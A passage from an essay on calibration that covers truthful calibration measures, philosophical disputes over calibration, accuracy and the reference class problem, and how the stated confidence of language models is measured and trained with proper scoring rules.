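However, this truthful measure still assesses only calibration, so it gives an uninformative forecaster only a small and temporary disadvantage. System A's error is zero. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 questions at random from a pool in which half the events have a 90% chance and half a 10% chance. The expected error is 0.0009 for honest forecasts and 0.0025 for always saying 50%. Both errors shrink toward zero as the test gets longer, while the corresponding Brier scores stay at 0.09 and 0.25.

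The problem is harder when the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, because it can then lie in later forecasts to offset earlier errors. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by selecting each forecast with probability one half, computing the smooth calibration error on the selected forecasts, and averaging over all possible selections. The forecaster can't know which of its past errors a later lie would offset, so it gains much less by lying. But the paper proves only that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most some constant multiple of the lowest achievable. If the constant were 3, a dishonest forecaster might still cut its error by two thirds.

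Another proposed measure, U-calibration, grades the forecaster by whichever proper scoring rule it does worst under. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) explains that U-calibration isn't truthful, even though the proper scoring rules are. An honest report is best under each fixed rule, but in U-calibration the rule depends on how the outcomes turn out.

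*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure for this setting can be perfectly truthful as well as complete and sound. The idea resembles Seidenfeld's record repair. Suppose a forecaster faces ten tosses of a fair coin, followed by ten events that are certain to happen. If all ten tosses come up tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, an honest forecaster will have ten forecasts of 50% for heads, with no heads, and ten correct forecasts of 100%. A forecaster who kept saying 50% would have twenty forecasts of 50%, of which exactly ten came true. In a long enough series of this kind, a measure that can recognize calibration must score the second record as better. A forecaster can therefore gain by planning to keep saying 50% if every toss comes up tails, and to be honest otherwise. This version of the argument assumes that the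 order of the forecasts doesn't matter, but the paper extends it to measures for which it does.

Because the opportunity is so rare, a measure can come extremely close to being truthful. Gokul and colleagues construct one by subtracting an allowance for luck from the smooth calibration error, setting any negative result to zero, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. The allowance shrinks as the test gets longer, but it can still be large. One permitted setting makes it 0.10 for 10,000 forecasts, which would reduce B's smooth calibration error of 0.04 to zero, so only the Brier term would distinguish B from a calibrated system. The Brier score is already a proper scoring rule, so an evaluator who mainly wants honest forecasts could use it alone.

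### Is calibration part of accuracy?

Philosophers disagree about why calibration and accuracy are connected. In his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Richard Pettigrew wanted to justify proper scoring rules without assuming that a good measure of accuracy must be proper. He proposed an axiom called Decomposition, under which a person's inaccuracy is a weighted sum of two distances. The first is from their credences to the calibrated counterpart, which replaces each credence with the frequency of truths among the propositions held at that credence. The second is from the counterpart to the truth.

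For the Brier score, both weights are 1. B's score of 0.17 is its squared distance from its counterpart (0.01) plus the counterpart's own score (0.16). Absolute error violates the axiom. B's average absolute error is 0.26 and its counterpart's is 0.32, so by that measure B would become less accurate if it corrected its calibration. Pettigrew proved that his axioms together allow only strictly proper rules.

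Levinstein (2017), in *Accuracy Uncomposed*, accepts the mathematics but argues that a theory of accuracy should explain calibration rather than assume it. He first objects to the intuition behind the axiom, which he thinks comes from weather forecasters who repeat the same few probabilities many times. Suppose someone's credences in rain on 1,000 days are all very close to 60%, but no two are exactly the same, and it rains on 600 of the days. Each credence then forms its own group, so the counterpart is the truth itself, and all of the person's inaccuracy counts as miscalibration. If the person had said exactly 60% every day, none of it would, even though the Brier score is about 0.24 in both cases. The problem of bins therefore also affects the philosophical definition.

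Levinstein also imagines someone who gives 70% to every claim in two equally large sets. One set is about the weather in Bristol, and 90% of its claims are true. The other is about toadstools, and 50% of its claims are true. This person is perfectly calibrated overall but unreliable on both subjects.

A further objection is that calibration depends on a person's credences as a whole. If someone gives 50% to two unrelated claims and to nothing else, the calibrated counterpart of the first credence depends partly on whether the second claim is true. This conflicts with Pettigrew's earlier reason for adding up inaccuracy claim by claim, which was that a set of credences is just a list, unlike a melody, whose notes form a whole.

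Levinstein's last objection is that Pettigrew holds accuracy to be the only fundamental source of value in beliefs, so calibration cannot be a second one. Calibration is also not a reliable sign of accuracy. Someone who gives 99% to a truth and 1% to its negation is miscalibrated, while someone who gives 50% to each is perfectly calibrated but much less accurate.

Williams and Pettigrew later replaced Decomposition with the weaker requirement drawn from Ramsey's toadstool example, that a single credence for a whole set of claims is best when it equals the frequency of truths. The example of 99% and 1% doesn't count against this requirement, which compares only people who each give a single credence to every claim. The requirement also avoids the objection about unrelated claims, since we can check each credence separately against the frequency in the set. Yet their shorter list of axioms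 permits the same scoring rules as Pettigrew's longer one. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had already shown that all these rules satisfy Decomposition, so the stronger axiom follows from the weaker one.

This seems a good answer to Levinstein, who had asked for a derivation of the link between calibration and accuracy. It doesn't support using calibration error as a score, which nobody in this dispute defends. Every rule that survives their arguments counts calibration error as one component of inaccuracy.

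Williams and Pettigrew suggest that calibration may be more basic than accuracy. If a person divides claims into groups and treats the claims in each group alike, the best credence for each group is the fraction of its claims that are true. If every claim has its own group, that fraction is 1 or 0, so perfect calibration is the same as perfect accuracy. They acknowledge that some groupings are foolish. Someone who puts a logical truth and a contradiction in the same group can do no better than to give each 50%.

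## Whether calibration can apply to a single claim

The choice of group matters most to someone who has only one claim to judge. A patient who reads that a system gives a 90% probability that their lump is harmless wants to know whether to rely on that figure. The system's record on other people's lumps matters to the patient only if it is relevant to theirs.

There is an argument that calibration can't help the patient. Calibration relates a probability given to each of many claims to the share of those claims that are true. A single claim is just true or false, so a single 90% can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. We could still calculate a calibration error for it, which would be 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, but this is the absolute error, which is not a proper score.

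This argument seems right, but it leaves open whether a system's record on other claims can justify relying on its number for this one.

### Von Mises, Reichenbach and Hájek

Richard von Mises thought that no record could give a single case a probability. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he says that the only aim of probability theory is to describe mass phenomena and repetitive events, such as games of chance. A probability of death therefore belongs to a class, such as insured men of 41 who live in one country and don't do dangerous work, and not to any one of these men, even if we know his health in detail. Von Mises argued that narrowing the class by adding more of the man's characteristics wouldn't solve this, because the process has no end.

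An insurer can accept this because it needs only the total number of deaths. But this is less helpful to the man, who may have to decide whether to buy an annuity.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach also identified probabilities with frequencies, but he wanted to apply them to single cases. In a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes, he considers whether to estimate a tubercular forty-year-old man's risk of death from the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis. He answers that we should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". Narrowness and reliability conflict, because a narrower class usually contains fewer cases and so gives less reliable statistics. Fetzer, in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, called the choice of class perhaps the most difficult problem for Reichenbach's theory.

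In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects not only frequentism but every interpretation of probability that can explain why probabilities should guide our beliefs and decisions. If a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, it depends on which features count as part of the set-up. If it measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, it depends on which evidence is included. A Bayesian who demands only coherence avoids the problem, but can't explain why one coherent number is a better guide than another. A Bayesian who wants credences to match known frequencies has to choose which frequencies to use.

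Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The man has one probability of dying given that he is forty and another given that he has tuberculosis. Both can be correct, and he has no further, unconditional probability of dying. But his doctor still has to decide which conditional probability to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling an individual's probability a credence doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective considerations should constrain the credence.

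### One claim in two classes

System B, from the earlier example, gave 50 claims a probability of 90%, and 40 of them came true. Suppose half of these claims were about elections and half about sport.

| B's claims at 90% | Came true | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Elections | 25 of 25 | 100% |
| Sport | 15 of 25 | 60% |

B now gives 90% to a new claim about an election. That figure is too low judged by B's past election claims, all of which came true, but too high judged by all its past 90% claims, one in five of which failed. Both frequencies are correct, and the new claim belongs to both classes. A firm that acts only on probabilities above 85% would go ahead if it used the record of election claims and hold back if it used the record of all 90% claims.

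A past record can never be evidence against narrowing the class. B's Brier score on the 50 claims was 0.17. It would have been 0.16 if B had said 80% every time, and 0.12 if B had said 100% for elections and 60% for sport. Further splits would lower the score or leave it unchanged, until every claim had its own class and the score was zero. So an evaluator can't use the fit to past claims to decide where to stop narrowing.

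The evaluator can at least check whether a split might be a coincidence. If the topic made no difference, all ten failures would fall in the same half of the claims only about once in 1,600 times. Such a split is therefore strong evidence that the topic matters, provided the evaluator chose it before seeing the results. An evaluator who tries a thousand irrelevant ways of halving the claims has almost an even chance of finding one that looks equally striking.

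### Hu's charge of fallacy

The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that a common defence of risk scores, such as those that predict whether someone will commit a crime, rests on a reference class fallacy. According to this defence, if the scores are calibrated within each racial group, a given score "means the same thing" for members of every group, so a judge can take it at face value. This assumes that the groups used to check calibration are the right reference classes for the individuals in them.

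Her example is Emily, a white woman of 20 with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to indicate a risk of 80%. Emily belongs to all of these groups:

| People with a score of 8 | Share who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| White 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated by race, age and the two combined, but not by sex. The average risk for a given score depends on the group, so it doesn't help to say that a score of 8 means an 80% risk "on average".

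Hu points out that if race were the right class for everyone, no further fact about Emily, such as her sex or a disability, should change our estimate of her risk. That is very implausible. Checking calibration in more groups would make the scores more informative. But Hu argues that the scores would have a consistent meaning only if they were calibrated in every group, which only a perfect predictor can achieve. For any other predictor, we can define a group that contains just the cases it got wrong. B's ten failures form such a group, since B gave each of them 90% and none came true.

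This is correct, but a person interpreting a score needs calibration only in groups that people can recognize before they know the outcome, as in Dawid's strictest test. Nobody can know in advance that a new claim belongs with B's failures, so nobody can use that group to revise the 90%. But people can recognize the group defined by Emily's sex, so Hu's main objection still stands. Multicalibration reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

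Hu also argues that solving the reference class problem would make calibration unnecessary, because we could then look up the frequency in the right class for each person. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone who asks a language model about a rare disease usually can't look up such a frequency, and the model's stated confidence may reflect evidence the person doesn't have.

In a blog post, Jessica Hullman (2024) explains that people whose only information is a calibrated prediction can't do better than treat it as the true probability. A doctor who has talked to the patient also has other information, so calibration may not be enough for the doctor to make the best decision.

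### Direct inference

Direct inference is the step from the frequency in a class to a credence about one of its members. Henry Kyburg, whose rules for choosing a class van Fraassen declined to adopt, later refined them with Choh Man Teng. Their rules use ranges, because a record gives only an estimate of a frequency:

- If one class is part of another and neither range contains the other, use the range for the narrower class.
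- If one class is part of another and one range contains the other, use the tighter range.
- If neither class is part of the other, use a range that covers both.

A standard 95% confidence interval for the frequency of true claims runs from 66% to 90% for all of B's 90% claims, and from 86% to 100% for its election claims. Neither range contains the other, so Kyburg and Teng's rules select the range for election claims. B's 90% for the new claim lies inside that range, so the record doesn't, after all, show that B was too cautious.

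Small changes in the record can sharply change the range these rules select. Suppose that 40 of the 50 claims still came true, but only eight were about elections, all of them correct. The election range would then be 63% to 100%. This contains the range for all claims, 66% to 90%, so the rules would select the range for all claims. If there were ten election claims, all correct, the election range would be 69% to 100%, and the rules would select that instead. The top of the selected range would rise from 90% to 100% because of two more successes, which add little evidence.

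A further difficulty arises when a claim belongs to two overlapping classes and we know the frequency in each class but not in their overlap, a case considered in Thorn (2019), *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. Suppose B's 90% claims about elections came true 95% of the time, its 90% claims about Kenya came true 60% of the time, and B has now made its first claim about a Kenyan election. Kyburg and Teng's third rule gives a range from 60% to 95%. That range may be too wide to act on, and the true frequency could still fall outside it if, for example, B turns out to be right about only 40% of Kenyan elections.

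Ideally, we would use a reference class that no one could divide into parts with different frequencies. But *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out that this requirement covers every possible way of dividing the data, so nobody can verify it with finite data.

### Treating the record as evidence

Bayesians can avoid choosing a single class by treating the whole record as evidence about the new claim. Suppose a reader starts by assuming that B is equally likely to have one success rate for both topics or a separate rate for each, and that every possible rate is equally likely. The record is about 240 times as probable if the rates are separate. Given the record, the reader should be about 96% confident in the new election claim. The figure is below 100% because a system that is right 95% of the time could easily get 25 claims right in a row.

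A reader who found the split only after trying a thousand others might start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it matters. That reader should end up about 82% confident, close to the frequency for all 50 claims.

This method uses all the evidence, and the answer changes gradually as the record grows. However, the choice of class becomes part of the reader's starting assumptions. The reader has to judge how relevant B's performance on sport is to its performance on elections, and reasonable people may disagree. Treating the record as evidence seems better than direct inference for a person deciding what to believe. For a published evaluation, a frequency in a named class has the advantage that others can check it without sharing the evaluator's assumptions.

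### Single-case chances

Another approach gives each case its own probability. On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a particular set-up, such as an unstable atom, to produce a result on one occasion. Fetzer wanted such propensities to replace long-run frequencies in the analysis of statistical laws. A forecast would then be right if it matched the propensity, with no need for a reference class. The theory still has to specify what belongs to the set-up, and *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve this problem by restating the theory using Judea Pearl's work on causality.

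Even if this succeeds, propensities are the wrong standard for most questions people ask language models. Two drugs either interact or they don't, so the chance that they do is already 1 or 0. If a system is 90% sure of the correct answer, its stated confidence is ten percentage points below the chance. To match the chance, the system would have to be certain of the correct answer, however weak its evidence.

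Future events may have chances between 0 and 1, but nobody can observe those chances directly. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, tries to derive probabilities from physics. Roughly, the probability of heads is one half because almost all possible initial conditions for a long series of tosses lead to heads about half the time. Hubert accepts that some of the things we call probabilities need a different interpretation. A 90% chance that a particular party will win an election may well be one of them.

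### Reliable processes

Reliabilists judge a single credence by the process that produced it. Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* (2018) starts with two people who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira remembers that about 90% of the days that followed days like today were sunny. Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. They will get the same score whatever the weather, but only Aafira's credence seems justified.

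Pettigrew discusses two accounts that explain the difference. Jeff Dunn calls a process reliable if it is well calibrated across actual cases and similar cases that could easily have occurred. If the process sometimes gives a credence of 0.6, about 60% of the claims it gives that credence must be true across all these cases. Weng Hong Tang starts from a credence's ground, the evidence on which the person actually based it. On his account, a credence of 0.9 is justified if the claim's objective probability, given that the person has this ground, is about 0.9.

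These accounts extend calibration to a single credence indirectly, through the process that produced it, but many processes can produce the same credence. Suppose someone sees a piece of red cloth on a desk and becomes confident that it is there. That confidence could come from a process that produces high confidence after every such experience, or from a better calibrated one that produces high confidence in good light and less in bad light. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it closely resembles the reference class problem.

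Pettigrew adapts a solution from Juan Comesaña, who describes a process by the ground it uses. The relevant process is then giving this credence to this claim on this ground. Pettigrew shows that, with this addition, exactly the same credences are justified on Dunn's account as on Tang's.

People can also ignore part of their evidence. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn where half the balls are white. They see that it is white and numbered 73, but they consider only the number and give a 50% probability that ball 73 is white. Pettigrew says this credence is justified by the ground they used, but not by all the evidence they had. A language model would similarly ignore evidence if its prompt included a document with the answer and it still gave a probability based only on how often such claims are true.

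Tang tried to deal with this by also requiring the credence to match the objective probability on every stronger ground the person has. Pettigrew objects with the example of a fair die that has landed on 2 or 3. Someone who learns exactly that can justifiably give 50% to an even number. Someone who learns separately that the number is below 4 and that it is above 1 has the same information, but Tang's rule would count their 50% as unjustified, because the chance of an even number given only that the number is below 4 is one in three.

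Pettigrew also argues that credences from a calibrated process are valuable because they can be expected to be accurate. His reason is that a continuous, strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the credence that equals the objective probability on the person's ground. He doesn't think calibration is valuable in itself, because it is too easy to achieve. He concludes that Dunn's and Tang's accounts identify the right credences but give the wrong reason for valuing them.

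This explains well how a reliable method and an accurate number are connected, but the process can't be described as specifically as Pettigrew describes it. His description includes the particular claim, so for settled questions the objective probability is again 0 or 1. For example, 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible situation, so a system that is 90% sure of this would always count as slightly underconfident, even if it gets one multiplication in ten wrong. To give the system credit for knowing its own error rate, we have to choose which other multiplications to group the claim with.

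The same choice arises for System B. If the process is "B gives 90%", B's stated probabilities are overconfident, since the success rate is 80%. If the process is "B gives 90% to a claim about an election", the record is compatible with good calibration.

Reliabilism narrows the choice, because the right description depends on what B relied on. If B uses polls for elections and fans' opinions for sport, there are two processes and the split is appropriate. An evaluator usually can't tell what B relied on from the answers alone, but could remove the polls from B's input and see whether its probabilities change.

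### Three questions about one number

Suppose B's new election claim turns out to be false. We can ask three questions about it, each with its own standard.

| Question | Standard | Result for B's 90% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim true? | The outcome | No |
| Was the number accurate? | A proper scoring rule | Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible |
| Was the method reliable? | Calibration in a class of claims from the same method | 25 of 26 election claims true; 40 of 51 claims at 90% true |

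A single Brier score of 0.81 doesn't show that B's method is bad. If tomorrow is sunny, Aafira and Halim will both have been right, each with a score of 0.01, and only the third question will distinguish them. The answer to that question depends on the class, since B's success rate is 96% in one class and 78% in the other. An evaluator therefore has to name the class along with the result.

People who have to defend a decision may need to answer a fourth question, whether 90% was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Hullman gives the example of doctors, who may have to show that they could not have made a better decision with the information they had. A calibration record can't show that the 90% was reasonable, because two calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities. She also notes that some forecasting algorithms achieve calibration by adding random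 noise to their predictions, which doesn't make any single prediction better informed. To defend the 90%, someone would have to examine the evidence for that particular claim.

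## What tests of AI confidence in answers measure

To test whether a language model's stated confidence is calibrated, an evaluator needs many answers and a way to tell which are right. Most evaluators use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The benchmark is the reference class, and the frequency is the share of answers at a given confidence level that are correct.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could give fairly well calibrated probabilities when the questions came in a suitable format. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration got worse after the training that turned it into an assistant.

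### A benchmark as a reference class

Some recent models still state far too much confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated between 90% and 100% confidence for almost every answer. In the "clean" condition, its 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. An accuracy of 98.5% would have meant about two errors instead of 21. In the "buried" condition, the average confidence was 98.4% and the accuracy was 81.4%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried one.

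Because GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence hardly varied, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy depended almost entirely on how hard the questions were. On an easier benchmark where it got 98% right, the same confidence would have been nearly perfectly calibrated. Calibration error therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark.

A model's skill at a task doesn't guarantee good calibration on it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3, the second-best performer, had an error of 0.27. The three models with similar overall errors differed more at the highest confidence level, which users are most likely to act on. Their errors at that level were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

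### A proper score on the same kind of answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, graded 15 models by the Brier score. They wrote 200 four-option questions, divided equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without direct access to them, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% expects a score of 0.1875.

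Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated exactly 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by always stating that figure, so the volunteer's variation was worth 0.103. The two final scores are almost the same, but the volunteer's numbers said much more about which answers to trust. (One volunteer tells us little about people in general.) The random guesser is also an easy opponent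 for an accurate model. A model with 82.7% accuracy that claimed to be certain of everything would score 0.173 and still win.

On the unknowable questions, the best models tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that. A frequentist has to count this as underconfidence. A Bayesian could reply that 25% is a sensible credence for someone who sees no reason to prefer any of the four options, and that the models had no evidence that their guesses were better than chance.

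### Does accuracy distort the comparison?

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and always state 90%.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90 of 100 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Y | 90% | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

X looks much better calibrated, although both models express confidence in exactly the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that accuracy confounds such comparisons. If a model always states q and its share of right answers is a, then

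expected calibration error = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If a model always states the same confidence q, and q is above 50%, its Brier score improves as its accuracy rises. Its calibration error also shrinks until accuracy reaches q.

Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones from the same family, and models with and without a reasoning mode, on five sets of questions. They measured confidence in three ways: by asking for a figure, by reading off the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and by checking how often repeated answers agreed. Larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.67 across 40 averages. They then repeated each comparison with three adjustments:

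- **Matching questions.** They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, a median of 78% of the total.
- **Matching accuracy.** They gave more weight to the stronger model's errors until its weighted accuracy equalled the weaker model's.
- **Matching answers.** They asked both models to rate the same pool of answers.

At least one adjustment reversed the ranking by calibration error in about 72% of 120 comparisons. The first two adjustments usually agreed, and the third often differed from both. All the models were open, so the rates may not carry over to commercial systems.

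These results show that a larger model can look better calibrated just because it makes fewer mistakes. The unadjusted ranking may still be right on the frequency standard, which compares stated confidence with accuracy. X's users, unlike Y's, can plan on nine right answers in ten.

The second adjustment can penalize good calibration. Suppose Model Z always states 75% and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.05, while X's is 0. To match Z's accuracy, an evaluator counts each of X's 90 right answers as 7/9 of an answer and each of its 10 errors as three. X now appears to be right 70% of the time, and its calibration error rises to 0.20. Z therefore scores better, even though X was perfectly calibrated on the questions it actually answered. The first adjustment has a related problem because it selects questions by whether the models got them right, which Dawid's condition for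 a fair check rules out.

The adjustments help researchers study whether scale or reasoning improves a model's judgment of its own answers. But someone deciding whether to rely on a model's stated 90% confidence needs to know the unadjusted error on questions like their own.

### How the evaluator asks

A calibration result also depends on the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested several versions of a prompt on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with ten options. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. These averages cover only the prompts for which at least 80% of the responses contained a readable figure.

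Evaluators must also decide how to score a question when the model gives no confidence figure. Some models in *ConfidenceBench* refused to quote from books, mostly on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with a confidence of 25%, because dropping refusals would help models that refuse the hardest questions. That seems reasonable, but part of these models' scores then depends on a confidence they never stated.

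Kim and Kang showed that the text before an answer can reverse which signal looks better calibrated. They also compared two prompts that did not ask for confidence, one containing only the question and the other asking for a short guess. Even between these prompts, the signal that looked better calibrated changed in 4 of 20 pairings. When they gave the models a correct answer to rate, the stated confidence depended on how they had written the answer.

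Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. They checked whether the estimate stays the same when someone rewords the prompt, whether it stays the same for answers with the same meaning, and whether it changes for answers with different meanings. Most methods did well on the first two tests and badly on the third.

The first test's score is 1 minus the typical spread of the estimates across prompts, so a method that gives every answer 90% gets a perfect score. The same method also gets a perfect score on the second test. Steady estimates are useful only if they also reflect differences between answers.

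Stated confidence can also vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked for the same rating repeatedly. For a Claude model, the typical spread was about 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro but nearly 13 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A single GPQA rating of 80% might easily have been 70% or 90%.

### The same question a hundred times

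An evaluator can ask a language model the same question 100 times and get 100 fresh answers by starting a new conversation each time. This doesn't work with a person, who would remember the earlier answers. Repeated sampling therefore seems to give frequentists a reference class they always lacked for a single case, one made up of repetitions of that case.

But the class consists of answers, and the fact in question doesn't change between runs. Suppose we ask a model 100 times when a treaty was signed. The correct year, 1912, comes up 60 times, 1911 comes up 25 times and 1913 comes up 15 times, so the model's success rate is 60%. The model could follow either of two rules for stating its confidence.

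| Rule | For 1912 | For 1911 | For 1913 | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the success rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| State the share of runs that give this answer | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.325 | 0.115 |

The first rule is perfectly calibrated over the 100 runs. But its numbers are incoherent as probabilities that each answer is true, because they add up to 180% for three incompatible years. The second rule is coherent and has a better Brier score, but its calibration error is large because every answer at 60% was right and every answer at 25% or 15% was wrong.

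When an AI system is asked many times what year a treaty was signed, its success rate is the probability that a randomly chosen run gives the right year. A firm that plans to run the system on the same task many times needs this number. Someone who already has the answer "1911" needs the probability, given the evidence, that the treaty was signed in 1911, and the success rate doesn't provide it.

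Xia and colleagues show the same problem in a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Their imaginary estimator gives every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to that question's success rate. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its Brier score 0.17. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.83, where 0.5 means no discrimination. The AUROC is high because the estimator separates easy questions from hard ones, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

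The share of runs that agree on an answer can be high even when the answer is wrong. If a model repeats a popular misconception in 95 of 100 runs, the agreement is 95%, but at most 5% of its answers are correct. To learn whether answers with 95% agreement are usually correct, an evaluator has to check many different questions, which again requires a benchmark.

An evaluator who reruns a question 100 times still has to choose the reference class. Developers can set how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. With none, all 100 runs would normally give the same answer, so the success rate would be 0% or 100%. The evaluator has to choose a setting and decide whether reworded versions of the question belong in the class.

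### Training on a proper score

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which rewards for a model's answers shape its later behaviour. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded right answer, and expressing uncertainty does not increase the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the squared error:

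Reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, −q² if it is wrong

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated probability, q, equals the true probability that the answer is right, p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

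Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with the log score brings this problem back. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would then earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and states 0% would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends to bounded proper scores, which excludes the log score because it is unbounded.

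The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions from HotpotQA that require facts from more than one text. For some questions, they removed relevant paragraphs so that the model would have reason to be unsure. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
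|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the usual reward, the model did about as badly on HotpotQA as if it had claimed certainty every time. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The error was still 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, so the model's confidence matched how often it was right mainly on the class of questions used in training.

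Even on HotpotQA, most of the gain came from calibration. The new model's Brier score was 0.21, and it would have scored 0.235 by always stating 62.1%. Its stated probabilities were therefore of rather little use for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious version of this weakness in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, trained with the same reward. The calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

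They trace this to how the training works. Before training, the models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model produces, and these models rarely produced low ones. Damani and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it describes the best possible behaviour and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

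Wang and colleagues address this by first training the model to state a wider range of figures. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the response was right, or 0% if it was wrong. With a success rate of 60%, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, but the model can now fit its targets better by distinguishing between its answers. This improved both calibration and discrimination under all five training methods they tried.

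*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a less successful attempt to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state confidence that reflects how much its own answers agree. The planned test gave a negative result, and the method worked only after a later change.

### Penalties for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this overconfidence to ordinary benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that gives that answer instead.

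They propose adding an instruction to existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% an error costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9. (At 75% the formula gives 3 points, although the paper prints 2.) Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers and abstains correctly at every threshold. An evaluator can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a number.

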